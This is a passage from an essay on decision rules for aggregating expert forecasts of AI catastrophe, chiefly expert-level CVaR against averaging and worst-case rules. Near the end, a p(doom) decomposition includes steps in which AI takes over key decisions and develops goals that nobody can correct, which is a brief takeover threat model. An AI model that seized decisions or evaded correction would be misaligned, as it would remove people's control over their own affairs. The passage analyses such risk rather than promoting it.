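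The maxmin rule allows every possible weighting of the experts, which Crès and colleagues call "a little extreme". They suggest a smaller set of weightings that leaves room for doubt but takes account of how many experts hold each view. Expert-level CVaR, which caps the weight on each expert, uses one such set.

Adding ten experts who forecast 0.1 per cent to the ten-expert panel halves the average and cuts CVaR at *k* = 5 from 37.5 to 22.5 per cent, but leaves the maximum unchanged. Using the maximum therefore discards useful information if the newcomers have studied the question independently. If they all repeat one optimistic paper, the maximum should not change, and an official using CVaR has to give them a single shared weight.

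Adding an expert to a panel can raise its highest forecast but never lower it. Suppose one expert in a hundred puts the chance of catastrophe at 90 per cent or more. A randomly chosen panel of ten has about a 10 per cent chance of including such an expert, and a panel of 200 about 87 per cent. An official who consults more experts will therefore tend to get a higher maximum, even though the danger is the same. In the 2023 survey of 1,321 AI researchers, about one in twenty gave answers of 70 per cent or more, so the maximum would be at least 70 per cent whatever the others answered.

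Expert-level CVaR has no such built-in tendency to rise. If each panel member is joined by a colleague with the same forecast, CVaR does not change, because each forecast keeps its share of the weight. On a small panel, one extreme new forecast can still raise it sharply. For example, adding an eleventh expert at 99 per cent raises CVaR at *k* = 5 from 37.5 to 70 per cent.

Without the expert at 50 per cent, the maximum falls by half, CVaR at *k* = 5 by slightly more than half, and the average by 45 per cent. The cap helps much less here than one might hope, because all three measures depend heavily, in proportional terms, on whether the official invited that expert.

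Statisticians have made a similar complaint about CVaR in general. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, prove that an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities can move CVaR by any amount, whereas value-at-risk resists such changes. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) reports a finding by Cont and colleagues that CVaR estimated from past losses is much more sensitive than value-at-risk to a single added observation.

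Shapiro and Li's proof requires unbounded losses, but no forecast can exceed 100 per cent. A mistake affecting some share of the base weight can therefore change expert-level CVaR by at most *k* times that share. That limit is still large, at 50 percentage points, when the mistake affects one expert in ten and *k* = 5.

Value-at-risk across the experts would be far steadier. At α = 0.8, it is the eighth-lowest forecast on the panel, 10 per cent, and it would stay there if the top expert left or if the top two both said 99 per cent. *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures* (2012) notes that, under the classical definition, a risk measure is robust only if it is essentially insensitive to the worst losses. The paper proposes treating robustness as a matter of degree, which a decision-maker trades against sensitivity to extremes. An official who wants the most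 worried experts to count has to accept that the result will depend on whether they are on the panel.

An expert who knows that the official uses the maximum can set the result by naming any figure above everyone else's. If the expert at 50 per cent says 99 instead, the maximum rises by 49 points, while CVaR rises by 24.5 points at *k* = 5 and by 9.8 points at *k* = 2. One expert's exaggeration can raise CVaR by at most the size of the exaggeration times the maximum weight CVaR allows one expert, which is 0.5 at *k* = 5 and 0.2 at *k* = 2.

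Experts can also exaggerate together. Under the capped rule, a group can receive all the weight only if its members' base weights add up to at least 1/*k*, which takes two experts at *k* = 5 and five at *k* = 2. The distance limit that Athanassoglou and Bosetti use also restricts every group, but at the distance that matches *k* = 2, one expert can hold up to 40 per cent of the weight and a pair up to 60 per cent, compared with 20 and 40 per cent under the cap.

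An honest expert can determine the maximum just by being very unsure. Crès and colleagues allow experts to report ranges, and they prove that the official can take the worst end of each range and then apply the weights, which gives the same result as checking every combination of values in those ranges. Suppose one of the two experts at 5 per cent is very unsure and instead reports "1 to 80 per cent". The maximum rises to 80 per cent, so the expert who claims to know least sets the budget, while CVaR at *k* = 2 rises from 19 to 34 per cent.

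A more drastic defence is to discard extreme forecasts. *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (2024) studies panels in which some members lie and each expert can give only one of two reports. If the liars are few enough, the best protection under one common measure of error is a truncated mean, which drops extreme reports before averaging. Dropping the highest and lowest forecasts from the ten-expert panel gives an average of 6.1 per cent, whether the top expert says 50 or 99. But the official would then ignore a sincere warning as readily as an invented one, whereas the cap would still give the warning some weight.

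### When the two rules are identical

Expert-level CVaR equals the highest forecast when the most pessimistic expert's base weight is at least 1 − α. The cap on that expert's weight, *k* times the base weight, is then at least 1, so that expert can take all the weight. If the base weight is less than 1 − α, some weight must go to a lower forecast, and CVaR falls below the maximum. If several experts tie for the highest forecast, the condition applies to their combined base weight.

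With equal weights, CVaR equals the highest forecast once α reaches 0.9 for a panel of 10, 0.95 for a panel of 20 and 0.99 for a panel of 100. An official who takes α = 0.95 from finance and applies it to ten experts has therefore adopted the maximum without meaning to, and the cap offers no protection on any of the four tests. With two experts, as in Woodward and Bishop's study, the threshold is α = 0.5 if both count equally.

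Equal weights also make the condition hold for every action, so the official's choices match those of the maxmin rule. If the weights differ, CVaR may equal the worst forecast for one action but not for another. For example, if Expert 1 has a base weight of 0.8, Expert 2 has 0.2 and *k* = 2, CVaR for continuing is 20 per cent, the same as the worst forecast. CVaR for pausing is 21 per cent, while the worst forecast is Expert 2's 30 per cent.

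### Who counts as credible

An official who uses the maximum must still decide which experts are credible, and that choice can matter more than any weighting. Field contrasts Roman Yampolskiy's forecast of 99 per cent with that of Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, who puts the probability at effectively zero. If the official admits both to the panel, LeCun's forecast does not change the maximum. CVaR at *k* = 5 rises to about 66 per cent and the average rises to 16.5 per cent.

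The result then depends entirely on whether Yampolskiy is credible. Price advises listening to experts "insofar as you can tell who they are", which is the point in dispute. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports tests that the philosopher David Resnik proposed for whether a threat is plausible, including coherence, explanatory power, precedent and simplicity. A forecast can do well on some of these and badly on others, but to take the maximum, the official has to classify each forecast as either credible or not.

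People do not usually treat credibility that way. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) models a patient who asks two doctors and two friends whether her health is good. If both doctors say 50 per cent and the friends say 20 and 80, she values an action that benefits her if she is healthy as though the chance of good health were 53 per cent. If both friends say 50 and the doctors say 20 and 80, she uses 38 per cent. She is therefore cautious when the doctors disagree but slightly optimistic when the friends do. The capped rule cannot reproduce that optimism, but it can give friends less influence than doctors by assigning them lower base weights.

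The same method can change the question from whether to admit an expert to how much weight to give them. In the next table, an expert who forecasts a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe joins the panel at different base weights, and the original ten share the remaining weight equally.

| Base weight of the disputed expert | Average | CVaR, *k* = 2 | CVaR, *k* = 5 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (excluded) | 9.9% | 19.0% | 37.5% | 50% |
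| 0.01 | 10.8% | 20.7% | 41.1% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 14.3% | 27.7% | 55.4% | 99% |
| 0.09 (same as the others) | 18.0% | 34.8% | 70.0% | 99% |

Under conditional value-at-risk, two advisers who disagree about the expert can settle on a weight between theirs. A mistake in that weight changes the resulting forecast less than wrongly including or excluding the expert does under the maximum. At *k* = 2, giving the expert a weight of 0.05 instead of excluding them changes the forecast by 8.7 percentage points, compared with 49 under the maximum.

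They also have to agree on the cap, because the expert's greatest possible influence is the base weight multiplied by *k*. With a base weight of 0.01, the expert can hold at most 2 per cent of the total weight at *k* = 2 and 20 per cent at *k* = 20. At *k* = 100 the expert can hold all of it, and the official is back to planning for a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe.

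## Arguments for and against capped pessimism

An official who uses expert-level CVaR will have to defend it to people who would rather average the forecasts or adopt the worst one. The rule is principled in the sense that it satisfies reasonable axioms of choice, but those axioms don't exclude the alternatives unless the official adds one designed for banks. Some critics reject the pessimism altogether.

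### Axioms for a worst case

The best-known defence of pessimism under ambiguity is a theorem that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published in 1989. They kept most of the axioms of expected-utility theory but weakened the independence axiom, which the choices in Ellsberg's example violate. Under independence, anyone who prefers one bet to another must still prefer it after each is mixed half-and-half with any third bet. Someone who prefers a bet on red to a bet on blue, for example, must still do so when the same bet on yellow is added to both.

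Gilboa and Schmeidler required the preference to hold only when the third option is a sure payment, which cannot offset ignorance about the urn. They also added an axiom, uncertainty aversion, under which a half-and-half mixture of two equally attractive bets must be at least as attractive as either bet. Suppose a bet on blue and a bet on yellow each pay £100. Half of each bet pays £50 if the ball is blue or yellow, and the chance of that is known to be two thirds, so the mixture removes the ambiguity.

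According to the theorem, people satisfy these axioms and a few routine ones exactly when they act as though they had a set of probability distributions and judged each action by its lowest expected utility over the set. An official who counts losses would judge each action by its highest expected loss. The maxmin rule therefore follows from conditions that look much milder than the rule. But the theorem does not specify which distributions belong in the set. If the set has only one, the official minimises expected loss. As Crès and colleagues note, a one-member set might reflect precise information or a habit of treating uncertain situations as though the chances were known.

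### From one decision-maker to a panel

Crès and colleagues add experts to Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiomatic theory by assuming that the official and all the experts follow the maxmin rule and agree on how good or bad each outcome is. An expert with a single forecast is a special case whose set contains only one distribution.

The official should at least prefer one action to another whenever every expert does. This unanimity requirement is too weak to produce a worst-case rule, because an official who always adopted the more favourable of two experts' valuations would also satisfy it. Crès and colleagues therefore use a stronger condition, under which the official must value an action at least as highly as a certain weighted average of the values of other actions whenever every expert does.

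In their example, one expert is certain of state 1 and another is certain of state 2. The first bet pays 1 in state 1, the second pays 1 in state 2, and a third option pays 0.5 for sure. Each expert values one bet at 1 and the other at 0, so the average is 0.5, the same as the sure payment. A cautious official who does not know which expert is right may value both bets at 0. The condition permits this but does not let the official's values for the two bets average more than 0.5, so disagreement among the experts can make the official more pessimistic than the experts are, but never more optimistic.

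Crès and colleagues prove that the condition holds exactly when the official takes the worst case over some closed and convex set Λ of weightings of the experts. With *Lᵢ* for the expected loss according to expert *i*, the official's figure is

max of Σ *wᵢLᵢ*, over all weightings *w* in Λ.

Expert-level CVaR is the case where Λ contains every weighting within the cap. This set is convex because the average of two such weightings is also within the cap.

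The theorem also holds for other sets of weightings. The panel's figure is 50 per cent if Λ contains every possible weighting, 9.87 per cent if it contains only the equal weighting, and 0.1 per cent if it contains only a weighting that gives everything to one of the experts at 0.1 per cent. The condition is therefore compatible with any figure from 0.1 to 50 per cent, and an official who wants the cap needs some other reason for it. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* derives the same kind of rule from conditions on whether to combine forecasts before or after new evidence arrives, and it also leaves the set of weightings open.

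Amarante and Ghossoub (2021), in *Aggregation of opinions and risk measures*, connect risk measures with expert opinion more directly by studying generalised averages that use a capacity in place of ordinary weights. A capacity gives each group of experts a weight, but the weights of two separate groups need not add up to the weight of the combined group. For expert-level CVaR, a group's weight is *k* times its base weight, up to a maximum of 1. With *k* = 2, the most worried expert on the panel has a weight of 0.2, the two most worried together have 0.4, and the five most worried have 1, so the other five add nothing. Multiplying each forecast by the weight its expert adds gives 0.2 × (50 + 25 + 10 + 5 + 5) = 19 per cent.

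Amarante and Ghossoub show that every coherent risk measure is a non-linear pool of opinions. This answers the complaint that CVaR is a banking formula unsuited to combining expert opinions. However, it gives little reason to prefer CVaR to other rules, since value-at-risk, which is not coherent, is also such a pool.

### Two rivals on the same panel

Athanassoglou and Bosetti's limit on the distance from equal weights defines another closed and convex set. For *N* experts, it contains every weighting with

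√( Σ (*wᵢ* − 1/*N*)² ) ≤ *b*.

At *b* = 0 all experts must have equal weight, and at *b* = √((*N* − 1)/*N*) one expert can hold all the weight. As long as no weight would become negative, the worst case adds *b* × √*N* standard deviations to the average forecast. The combined weight of *m* experts can be at most *m*/*N* + *b* × √(*m*(*N* − *m*)/*N*), or 1 if that figure exceeds 1.

With *b* = 0.19, the panel's figure is 19.0 per cent, the same as expert-level CVaR at *k* = 2. The distance limit gives the most worried expert 26 per cent of the weight and the two least worried 6 per cent each, whereas the cap gives the most worried expert 20 per cent and the two least worried nothing.

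The smooth ambiguity model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji introduced in 2005, uses one fixed set of weights and a curve. In the version that Bommier, Fabre and colleagues (2022), in *Disagreement Aversion*, describe, the combined figure is

ψ⁻¹( Σ *bᵢ* ψ(*pᵢ*) ).

The official transforms each forecast with an increasing function ψ, averages the results and then reverses the transformation. For losses, a cautious official chooses a ψ that grows ever more steeply, so that high forecasts count for more. An exponential curve gives

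(1/θ) × ln( Σ *bᵢ* e^(θ*pᵢ*) ),

with the forecasts written as fractions. When θ is close to 0 the result is close to the average, and as θ grows the result approaches the highest forecast. On the panel, θ = 5.3 gives 19.0 per cent. The model has axioms of its own. Stanca (2021) keeps unanimity, adds an axiom of ambiguity aversion and arrives at a rule that resembles it.

All three rules give 19 per cent for the original panel, but they respond differently when the forecasts change.

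| Change to the panel | CVaR, *k* = 2 | Distance limit, *b* = 0.19 | Smooth model, θ = 5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| Top forecast raised from 50% to 99% | 28.8% | 32.2% | 56.8% |
| Five lowest forecasts raised to 5% | 19.0% | 20.4% | 19.9% |
| Every forecast halved | 9.5% | 9.5% | 6.9% |

The cap protects most against a single extreme forecast, and the exponential curve protects very little. But the capped result stays the same even if the five least worried experts all raise their forecasts to 5 per cent, though most people would regard that as bad news.

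The last row shows why the smooth model violates the axioms of Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem. Halving every forecast is like replacing an action with a 50% chance of that action and a 50% chance of no loss, which under the axioms must halve the figure. The smooth model cuts it by almost two thirds, so an official who used that model would pay more for a programme that halved the risk. A supporter of the model could reply that halving the forecasts also halves the gaps between them, and that less disagreement calls for less caution.

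Athanassoglou and Bosetti accept that some readers may reject their measure of distance, or reject ambiguity aversion as a basis for rational choice. They suggest that these readers treat the method as a sensitivity analysis, in which the official starts from equal weights and gradually loosens the limit. If the best decision soon changes, the experts' weights deserve more careful thought. The official can use the capped rule in the same way, without relying on any axioms, by raising *k* step by step from 1.

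### An axiom from banking

Some sets of axioms are satisfied only by CVaR. In *Risk Concentration and the Mean-Expected Shortfall Criterion*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) credit Ruodu Wang and Ričardas Zitikis with the first economic justification of this type. Under Wang and Zitikis's central axiom, a bank gets no discount for combining investments that do badly in the same stressed conditions. Han and colleagues replace it with a less demanding axiom of aversion to such concentration. CVaR is the only family of risk measures that satisfies this axiom and three standard ones.

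Adding a second danger to the ten-expert example shows what the no-discount axiom would mean for experts. Suppose the five most worried experts think this danger adds 10 percentage points to the expected loss, and the other five think it adds nothing. With *k* = 2, the CVaR is 19 for the first danger, 10 for the second and 29 for both. Under the distance limit, the separate figures are 19.0 and 8.0, but the combined figure is 26.1, so the official gets a discount of about one point. The discount arises because the worst weighting for the first danger gives the most weight to the most worried expert, while the worst weighting for the second spreads the extra weight evenly over the five who think it adds to the loss.

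A bank regulator has good reason to refuse such discounts, because investments that fail together can bring down a bank. It is less clear why an official should refuse them when the "stressed conditions" are the possibility that a particular group of experts is right. An official who accepts the axiom still has to choose α, because the theorem singles out the whole CVaR family and no particular level within it.

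### Whether the average already contains the disagreement

A Bayesian, who expresses all uncertainty as probabilities, would say the average forecast already reflects the disagreement, because each expert's base weight is the chance that he or she is right. Crès and colleagues call this reading of the weights the "truth metaphor". On this view, an official who raises the figure to 19 per cent because the experts disagree counts the disagreement twice.

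A theorem also supports averaging. It is modelled on one that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 about combining people's preferences. Crès and colleagues explain that if the official has a single probability for each event, those probabilities are a weighted average of the experts' if and only if the official follows every unanimous preference of the experts for one choice over another, however the outcomes are valued. An official who put the probability of the catastrophe at 60 per cent, for example, would accept some bets that all ten experts considered bad.

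This supports using some weighted average, but it doesn't show that the weights should be equal. For a single event, any probability from 0.1 to 50 per cent passes the test, including 19 per cent. Expert-level CVaR also respects unanimity, since if every expert gives one action a lower expected loss than another, that action can't have the higher CVaR. The dispute is over the assumption that the official should have one probability for all purposes, because the capped rule uses 19 per cent for some actions and 0.74 per cent for others.

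Using two probabilities can lose money. In Ellsberg's urn, an official with *k* = 2 values £100 bets on blue and on yellow at about £16 each, but at £67 together. A dealer could therefore buy both for £34 by offering £17 for each separately. The official can avoid this by considering each sale alongside everything else they hold, since they would then see that selling one bet removes the hedge. This is harder for a government whose departments decide on their programmes separately.

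Theorists still disagree about whether ambiguity aversion is rational, and Berger and Bosetti summarise both sides in *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?* Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argue that ambiguity aversion leads to irrational behaviour, such as avoiding information. Gilboa and several co-authors reply that rational people may violate the Bayesian axioms because they recognise that they lack the information the theory requires. They call a choice objectively rational if the person making it can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince that person that it is wrong. Averaging forecasts of AI risk with equal weights is hardly objectively rational, because the official chose those weights for lack of any reason to prefer one expert.

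Bommier and colleagues report the common complaint that averaging treats a scientific consensus the same as a wide disagreement with the same average. A Bayesian can accept this. The official might learn more from further research in one case than in the other, but if a decision is due today, the chance of catastrophe is the same in both. This argument is convincing if the base weights express what the official believes about who is right. If they are only placeholders, so is the 9.87 per cent, and the official has some reason to check the result under other weights.

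The Harsanyi-style argument also depends on the experts sharing the official's values. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, considers a planner who must respect differences in both values and beliefs. This planner has to ignore some people unless everyone agrees on which probability distribution is most plausible. An official can avoid this result by asking experts only for probabilities and letting elected politicians judge how bad each outcome is.

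### Caution in the loss or in the weights

Other critics accept that extinction calls for extra caution but would apply it by increasing the loss assigned to a catastrophe. For the panel, multiplying that loss by 1.93 has the same effect on the expected loss as raising the probability from 9.87 to 19 per cent, without changing the forecasts.

Treating extinction as a greater loss suits caution about irreversibility, but not caution about disagreement. To imitate the cap, an official would have to count extinction as 1.93 times as bad while the experts disagree, then return to the original figure if they came to agree, even though extinction would be just as bad.

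Hill (2026) argues in *Confidence, aggregation and decision* that many cautious rules feed the experts' probabilities straight into the decision, which makes it hard to tell whether a departure from averaging reflects a judgement about the experts or an attitude to uncertainty. Crès and colleagues say that their set of weightings may reflect both. If an official chose *k* = 2, nobody could tell from the result whether the official trusted the pessimists more than the equal weights suggest or disliked uncertainty.

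Hill proposes that a scientific representative prepare nested sets of probabilities, with larger sets corresponding to judgements that deserve more confidence. The decision-maker chooses a set according to how much confidence the decision requires, which depends on its importance. The capped weightings are nested in the same way, because every weighting permitted at *k* = 2 is also permitted at *k* = 5. A government's scientific adviser could therefore set the base weights from what is known about the experts and report the panel's figure for several values of *k*. A minister would choose among them and answer for that choice in public.

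### Freezing or boiling water

In an example from Athanassoglou and Bosetti, one expert says a container of water is freezing and another says it is boiling. This seems to count against any rule that blends experts' forecasts. They suggest that if one of the two must be right, the decision-maker should either loosen the limit to *b* = √½, so that either expert can be given all the weight, or use a different method. Loosening the limit this way would turn the capped rule back into one that uses only the worst forecast.

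But the example illustrates averaging temperatures better than averaging probabilities. An equal blend of the two experts' distributions gives a 50 per cent chance of freezing water, a 50 per cent chance of boiling water and no chance of tepid water. If putting a bare hand in the container causes a loss of 10 whether the water is freezing or boiling, every blend of the distributions gives an expected loss of 10, so blending could never make the bare hand look safe. The mistake would come from replacing the distribution with its average temperature before working out the loss.

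An official could make that mistake with AI by averaging experts' forecasts of, say, how fast AI will improve, and then calculating the danger at the average speed. The mistake cannot arise when there is a single catastrophe with a fixed loss.

### Agreement for different reasons

Bommier and colleagues criticize the unanimity condition that both averaging and expert-level CVaR rely on. In their example, a chief executive is considering a project that returns 10 in a good state, 0 in a neutral state and −10 in a bad state. One of two experts is certain of the neutral state, while the other gives the good and bad states a 50% chance each. Both expect an average return of 0, so any rule that respects unanimity must rate the project as highly as doing nothing.

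The authors call this unanimity spurious because the experts reach the same average for incompatible reasons. The first expert may be right that the project cannot make a profit while the second is right that a loss is likely. A chief executive who is averse to disagreement, in the authors' sense, would therefore turn the project down. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions (2025)* traces an impossibility theorem about group decisions to the same kind of superficial agreement, which can arise even when everyone has the same set of plausible beliefs.

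Bommier and colleagues propose combining the experts' probabilities before calculating the expected result. For each possible return, the chief executive asks every expert for the chance of getting at least that much and combines the answers cautiously. In the most cautious case, the chance of getting at least 0 is 50 per cent, from the second expert, and the chance of getting 10 is zero, from the first. Returns of −10 and 0 are then equally likely, so the expected return is −5, which is lower than either expert's expected return.

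They concede that unanimity is natural if the decision-maker can be sure that one of the experts is right. Their argument rests on the more likely situation in which no expert is completely right, and it is a serious argument when applied to AI risk.

When there are only two outcomes, however, the two orders of calculation give the same answer. The probability of catastrophe then determines each expert's whole distribution, so experts who agree on the expected loss must also agree on the distribution.

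The objection applies again when the official counts disasters of different sizes. Suppose extinction has a loss of 1 and a lesser disaster has a loss of 0.1. One expert gives extinction a 2 per cent chance and the lesser disaster no chance, while another gives extinction no chance and the lesser disaster a 20 per cent chance. Both put the expected loss at 0.02, so expert-level CVaR is 0.02 for every *k*. The most cautious combination of their distributions uses the second expert's 20 per cent chance of losing at least 0.1 and the first expert's 2 per cent chance of losing 1. Its expected loss is 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.038, almost twice the expert-level CVaR.

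A different kind of spurious agreement can arise even with two outcomes. Hill imagines a two-member central bank committee considering a rise in interest rates. Laura, a labour-market specialist, gives a 90 per cent chance that the rise will do little harm to the labour market and a 10 per cent chance that it will do little harm to real estate. Ray, a real-estate specialist, gives the opposite figures. Both put the chance that both sectors escape serious harm at 9 per cent, so every weighted average of their views also gives 9 per cent. But if the committee follows each member in that member's own field, each sector has a 90 per cent chance of escaping serious harm, and the chance that both escape must be at least 80 per cent.

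Two AI experts could both put the risk of catastrophe at 9 per cent for different reasons. One might expect dangerous systems but trust the safeguards, while the other thinks the systems are probably safe but doubts the safeguards. Expert-level CVaR would be 9 per cent at every *k*, because the experts' totals are the same. If each expert were better informed about the part that worries them, the true risk could be far higher. The official can detect this only by asking for the probability of each step as well as the total, and by weighting the experts separately for each step.

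### How climate negotiators choose

An official might also defend capped pessimism by arguing that other policymakers share it. Berger and Bosetti tested for such an attitude at the United Nations climate conference in Paris in December 2015. Their 80 volunteers came from 49 countries and included 43 climate negotiators, as well as researchers and representatives of campaign groups.

Each volunteer could win 50 euros by correctly guessing whether a ball drawn from an urn would be red or black. They chose the colour and which of two urns to bet on, or said they were indifferent. One urn always held 50 red and 50 black balls. In one comparison, the other urn held 100 balls in unknown proportions, as in Ellsberg's experiments. In another, nobody knew the other urn's contents, but one expert believed all the balls were red and a second believed they were all black. The instructions described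 both experts as experienced, with excellent track records.

Of the participants, 57.5 per cent preferred the known urn to the urn with unknown proportions, and 51 per cent preferred it to the urn that divided the experts. A third comparison tested whether people just had trouble with two-stage probabilities. A coin toss decided whether the other urn held only red or only black balls, so the chance of winning was again one half. Of the 46 people who avoided the unknown proportions, 22 were indifferent in this comparison, so trouble with such probabilities cannot easily explain their choices. Aversion was more common among 189 university students, at 70 per cent for the unknown proportions and 62 per cent for the divided experts. *Aggregating imprecise or conflicting beliefs* (Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker, 2012) also reports two experiments in which attitudes to ambiguity affected how people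 combined beliefs.

These results are evidence of what policymakers prefer, but they cannot settle whether that preference is rational. Respondents could have chosen their colour by tossing a coin, which would have given them exactly a 50 per cent chance of winning with any urn. Those who insisted on the known urn therefore neither improved their odds nor gave anything up. The stakes were also small, and only one respondent in fifty was to play for real money.

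Even as a guide to attitudes, the study offers limited support to an official. With two equally weighted experts, any *k* above 1 means preferring the known urn to the one on which the experts disagreed, as 51 per cent of participants did. Another 29 per cent were indifferent, as an official who averages the experts would be. No value of *k* can account for the remaining 20 per cent, who preferred the disputed urn.

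## From weighted forecasts to a mitigation decision

Applying expert-level CVaR at α = 0.8 to the ten-expert panel gives 37.5 per cent, but an official cannot set a budget from that figure alone. The right budget also depends on how far spending can reduce the danger, and the experts may disagree about that too.

In Jones's budget model, only the part of the risk that spending could remove affects the best budget. An expert who puts the risk at 1 per cent and thinks spending could remove half of it therefore supports the same budget as one who puts it at 50 per cent and thinks spending could remove a hundredth of it. In the baseline case, the best budget is 15.8 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) if spending could remove half the risk, 5.9 per cent if it could remove a fifth, and zero if it could remove a tenth. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn assumptions,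 including a starting risk between 0 and 2 per cent. The best budget averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs.

### Two forecasts from each expert

The official should therefore ask every expert for two probabilities of catastrophe, one without the proposed measure and one with it. Saeri and colleagues came close to this with their two scenarios. For dangerous AI capabilities, the mean forecast fell from 21.5 per cent but stayed above 10 per cent with practical safeguards in place, so on average the experts expected the safeguards to remove at most slightly more than half the risk.

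Those means do not show whether the most worried experts expected the largest or the smallest cuts. The capped rule depends on this, so the official has to keep each expert's two answers together. The experts also assessed the safeguards as a bundle, so their answers cannot be used to value any single safeguard.

The official can compare a measure's benefit with its cost by expressing both as a share of the loss from a catastrophe. A cost of *c* that is sure to be incurred raises CVaR by exactly *c*, so the measure is worth adopting if its credit, the amount by which it lowers the CVaR of the forecasts, is more than *c*. The same test works if the official uses the average or the worst credible forecast instead of CVaR.

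Suppose all ten experts expect a measure to remove a fifth of the risk. Every rule's figure then falls by a fifth.

| Rule | Without the measure | With the measure | Credit | If it costs 5% | If it costs 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 9.9% | 7.9% | 2.0% | Reject | Reject |
| Expert-level CVaR, α = 0.8 | 37.5% | 30.0% | 7.5% | Adopt | Reject |
| Worst credible forecast | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% | Adopt | Adopt |

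At α = 0.5, the credit is 3.8 per cent, so a less cautious user of the capped rule would reject the measure at either price.

These prices are far higher than they sound, because Jones values an average American's remaining life at about 180 years of consumption. Five per cent of the loss is therefore nine years of everyone's consumption. Spending 1 per cent of income a year for ten years costs a tenth of a year's income, or about 0.06 per cent of the loss. At that price, a measure passes under the average if it removes more than about 0.6 per cent of each expert's forecast, and under CVaR at α = 0.8 if it removes more than about 0.15 per cent. For this panel, a cheap measure that every expert thinks even slightly effective would pass under all three rules. The choice of rule matters when a measure is very expensive, when it barely works, or when the experts disagree about whether it works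 at all.

### When pessimism argues against prevention

For example, two equally weighted camps might put the probability of catastrophe at 2 per cent and 90 per cent. The less worried camp thinks a programme of safety research would cut the risk to 0.5 per cent, while the more worried camp thinks the research would come too late to reduce the risk.

The average forecast falls from 46 to 45.25 per cent, a credit of 0.75 points. Expert-level CVaR at α = 0.5 gives all the weight to the more worried camp, so it is 90 per cent with or without the research, and the credit is zero. The worst credible forecast also gives a credit of zero. Under both of these rules, doing the research would be neither better nor worse than not doing it, even if it were free, although nobody expects it to do harm and half the experts expect it to remove three quarters of the risk.

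A second measure, perhaps an emergency plan for shutting down dangerous systems, reverses the pattern by lowering the 90 per cent forecast to 88.5 per cent and leaving the 2 per cent forecast unchanged. Its credit is again 0.75 percentage points under the average, but 1.5 under CVaR.

| Measure | Less worried camp | More worried camp | Average | CVaR, *k* = 1.5 | CVaR, *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
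| Safety research | 2% to 0.5% | 90%, no change | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Emergency plan | 2%, no change | 90% to 88.5% | 0.75 | 1.125 | 1.5 |

If the same permitted weighting is worst before and after a measure, the credit for the measure is Σ *wᵢdᵢ*, where *dᵢ* is the cut in risk that expert *i* expects and *wᵢ* is that expert's weight in the worst weighting. If the measure changes the order of the forecasts, the credit lies between the average cut under the new worst weights and the average cut under the old ones. When the weighting stays the same, the capped rule gives a measure more credit than the average does if the experts who gain weight expect larger cuts than those who lose it. If they expect smaller cuts, the capped rule gives the measure less credit, so the more cautious rule supports less prevention.

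Unlike saturation, this fatalism arises only when the experts disagree about how well the measure works. It can be defended, because if the more worried camp is right, the research money is wasted and could have gone to the hospitals. But an official who adopted the capped rule to be careful may be surprised that it assigns less money to safety research than plain averaging does.

The worried experts' doubts may also apply to single measures and not to a package. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, break the probability of catastrophe into four steps: AI that can outperform people at all economically valuable work arrives (*p₁*), it takes over the most important decisions (*p₂*), and its goals either conflict with human flourishing from the start (*p₃*) or come to do so later in a way that nobody can correct (*p₄*). Their formula is equivalent to

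probability of catastrophe = *p₁p₂* × [1 − (1 − *p₃*)(1 − *p₄*)].

To their knowledge nobody has asked experts for the four probabilities, so they invented values that roughly reproduce well-known public estimates. The next table treats three of these cases as an equally weighted panel. It shows how many percentage points each forecast falls if a measure halves *p₃* alone, or *p₃* and *p₄* together.

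| Forecast without the measure | Halving *p₃* | Halving *p₃* and *p₄* |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.8 | 25.0 |
| 48% | 5.0 | 20.2 |
| 15% | 3.6 | 7.4 |
| Credit under the average | 4.2 | 17.5 |
| Credit under the worst forecast | 3.8 | 25.0 |

In the 85 per cent case, *p₃* and *p₄* are both 90 per cent, so if one failure is prevented, the other usually still happens. Greater pessimism slightly lowers the value of the single measure but raises the value of the package by almost half. An official who tested each measure separately could therefore reject both, even though the most worried expert would strongly support them together.

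Where the fatalism is real, the official can soften it by lowering *k* from 2 to 1.5 or by blending the average equally with CVaR at *k* = 2. Either change restores half of the average's credit for safety research. The official could instead use the minmax regret rule, which *Uncertainty and Decision Making in Climate Change Economics* (Heal and Millner, 2014) describes as less conservative than maxmin. Regret is the difference between what an action achieves and what the best action would have achieved in the same circumstances, and the rule picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose the safety research costs 0.5 points. If the official buys it and the worried camp is right, the regret is the wasted 0.5. If the official declines and the other camp is right, the regret is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. Under the rule, the official therefore buys the research. With these two camps,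 that holds at any price below 0.75 points, the same limit as under the average.

### Twelve scientists and an ocean current

Climate economists have studied the same problem using real experts' forecasts. In *Managing Catastrophic Climate Risks under Model Uncertainty Aversion*, Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni ask how much more a decision-maker should cut emissions when scientists disagree about the probability of a catastrophe.

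In Berger and colleagues' basic model, spending on abatement today lowers the probability of a later catastrophe with a fixed loss. Each expert has a separate curve relating that probability to the amount of abatement. The decision-maker combines the experts' curves using the smooth ambiguity model, which gives pessimists extra influence without a hard cap. Berger and colleagues measure disagreement by the variance of the experts' probabilities at each level of abatement.

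Their main theorem states that disagreement raises the best level of abatement if the variance shrinks as abatement increases, and lowers it if the variance grows. This applies to a decision-maker whose aversion to ambiguity does not depend on how good the prospects are. Someone whose aversion weakens as prospects improve also abates more when the variance is constant, and someone whose aversion strengthens abates less.

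The link between variance and prevention comes from a short calculation. With *p* for an expert's probability and *p′* for its rate of change as abatement *a* increases,

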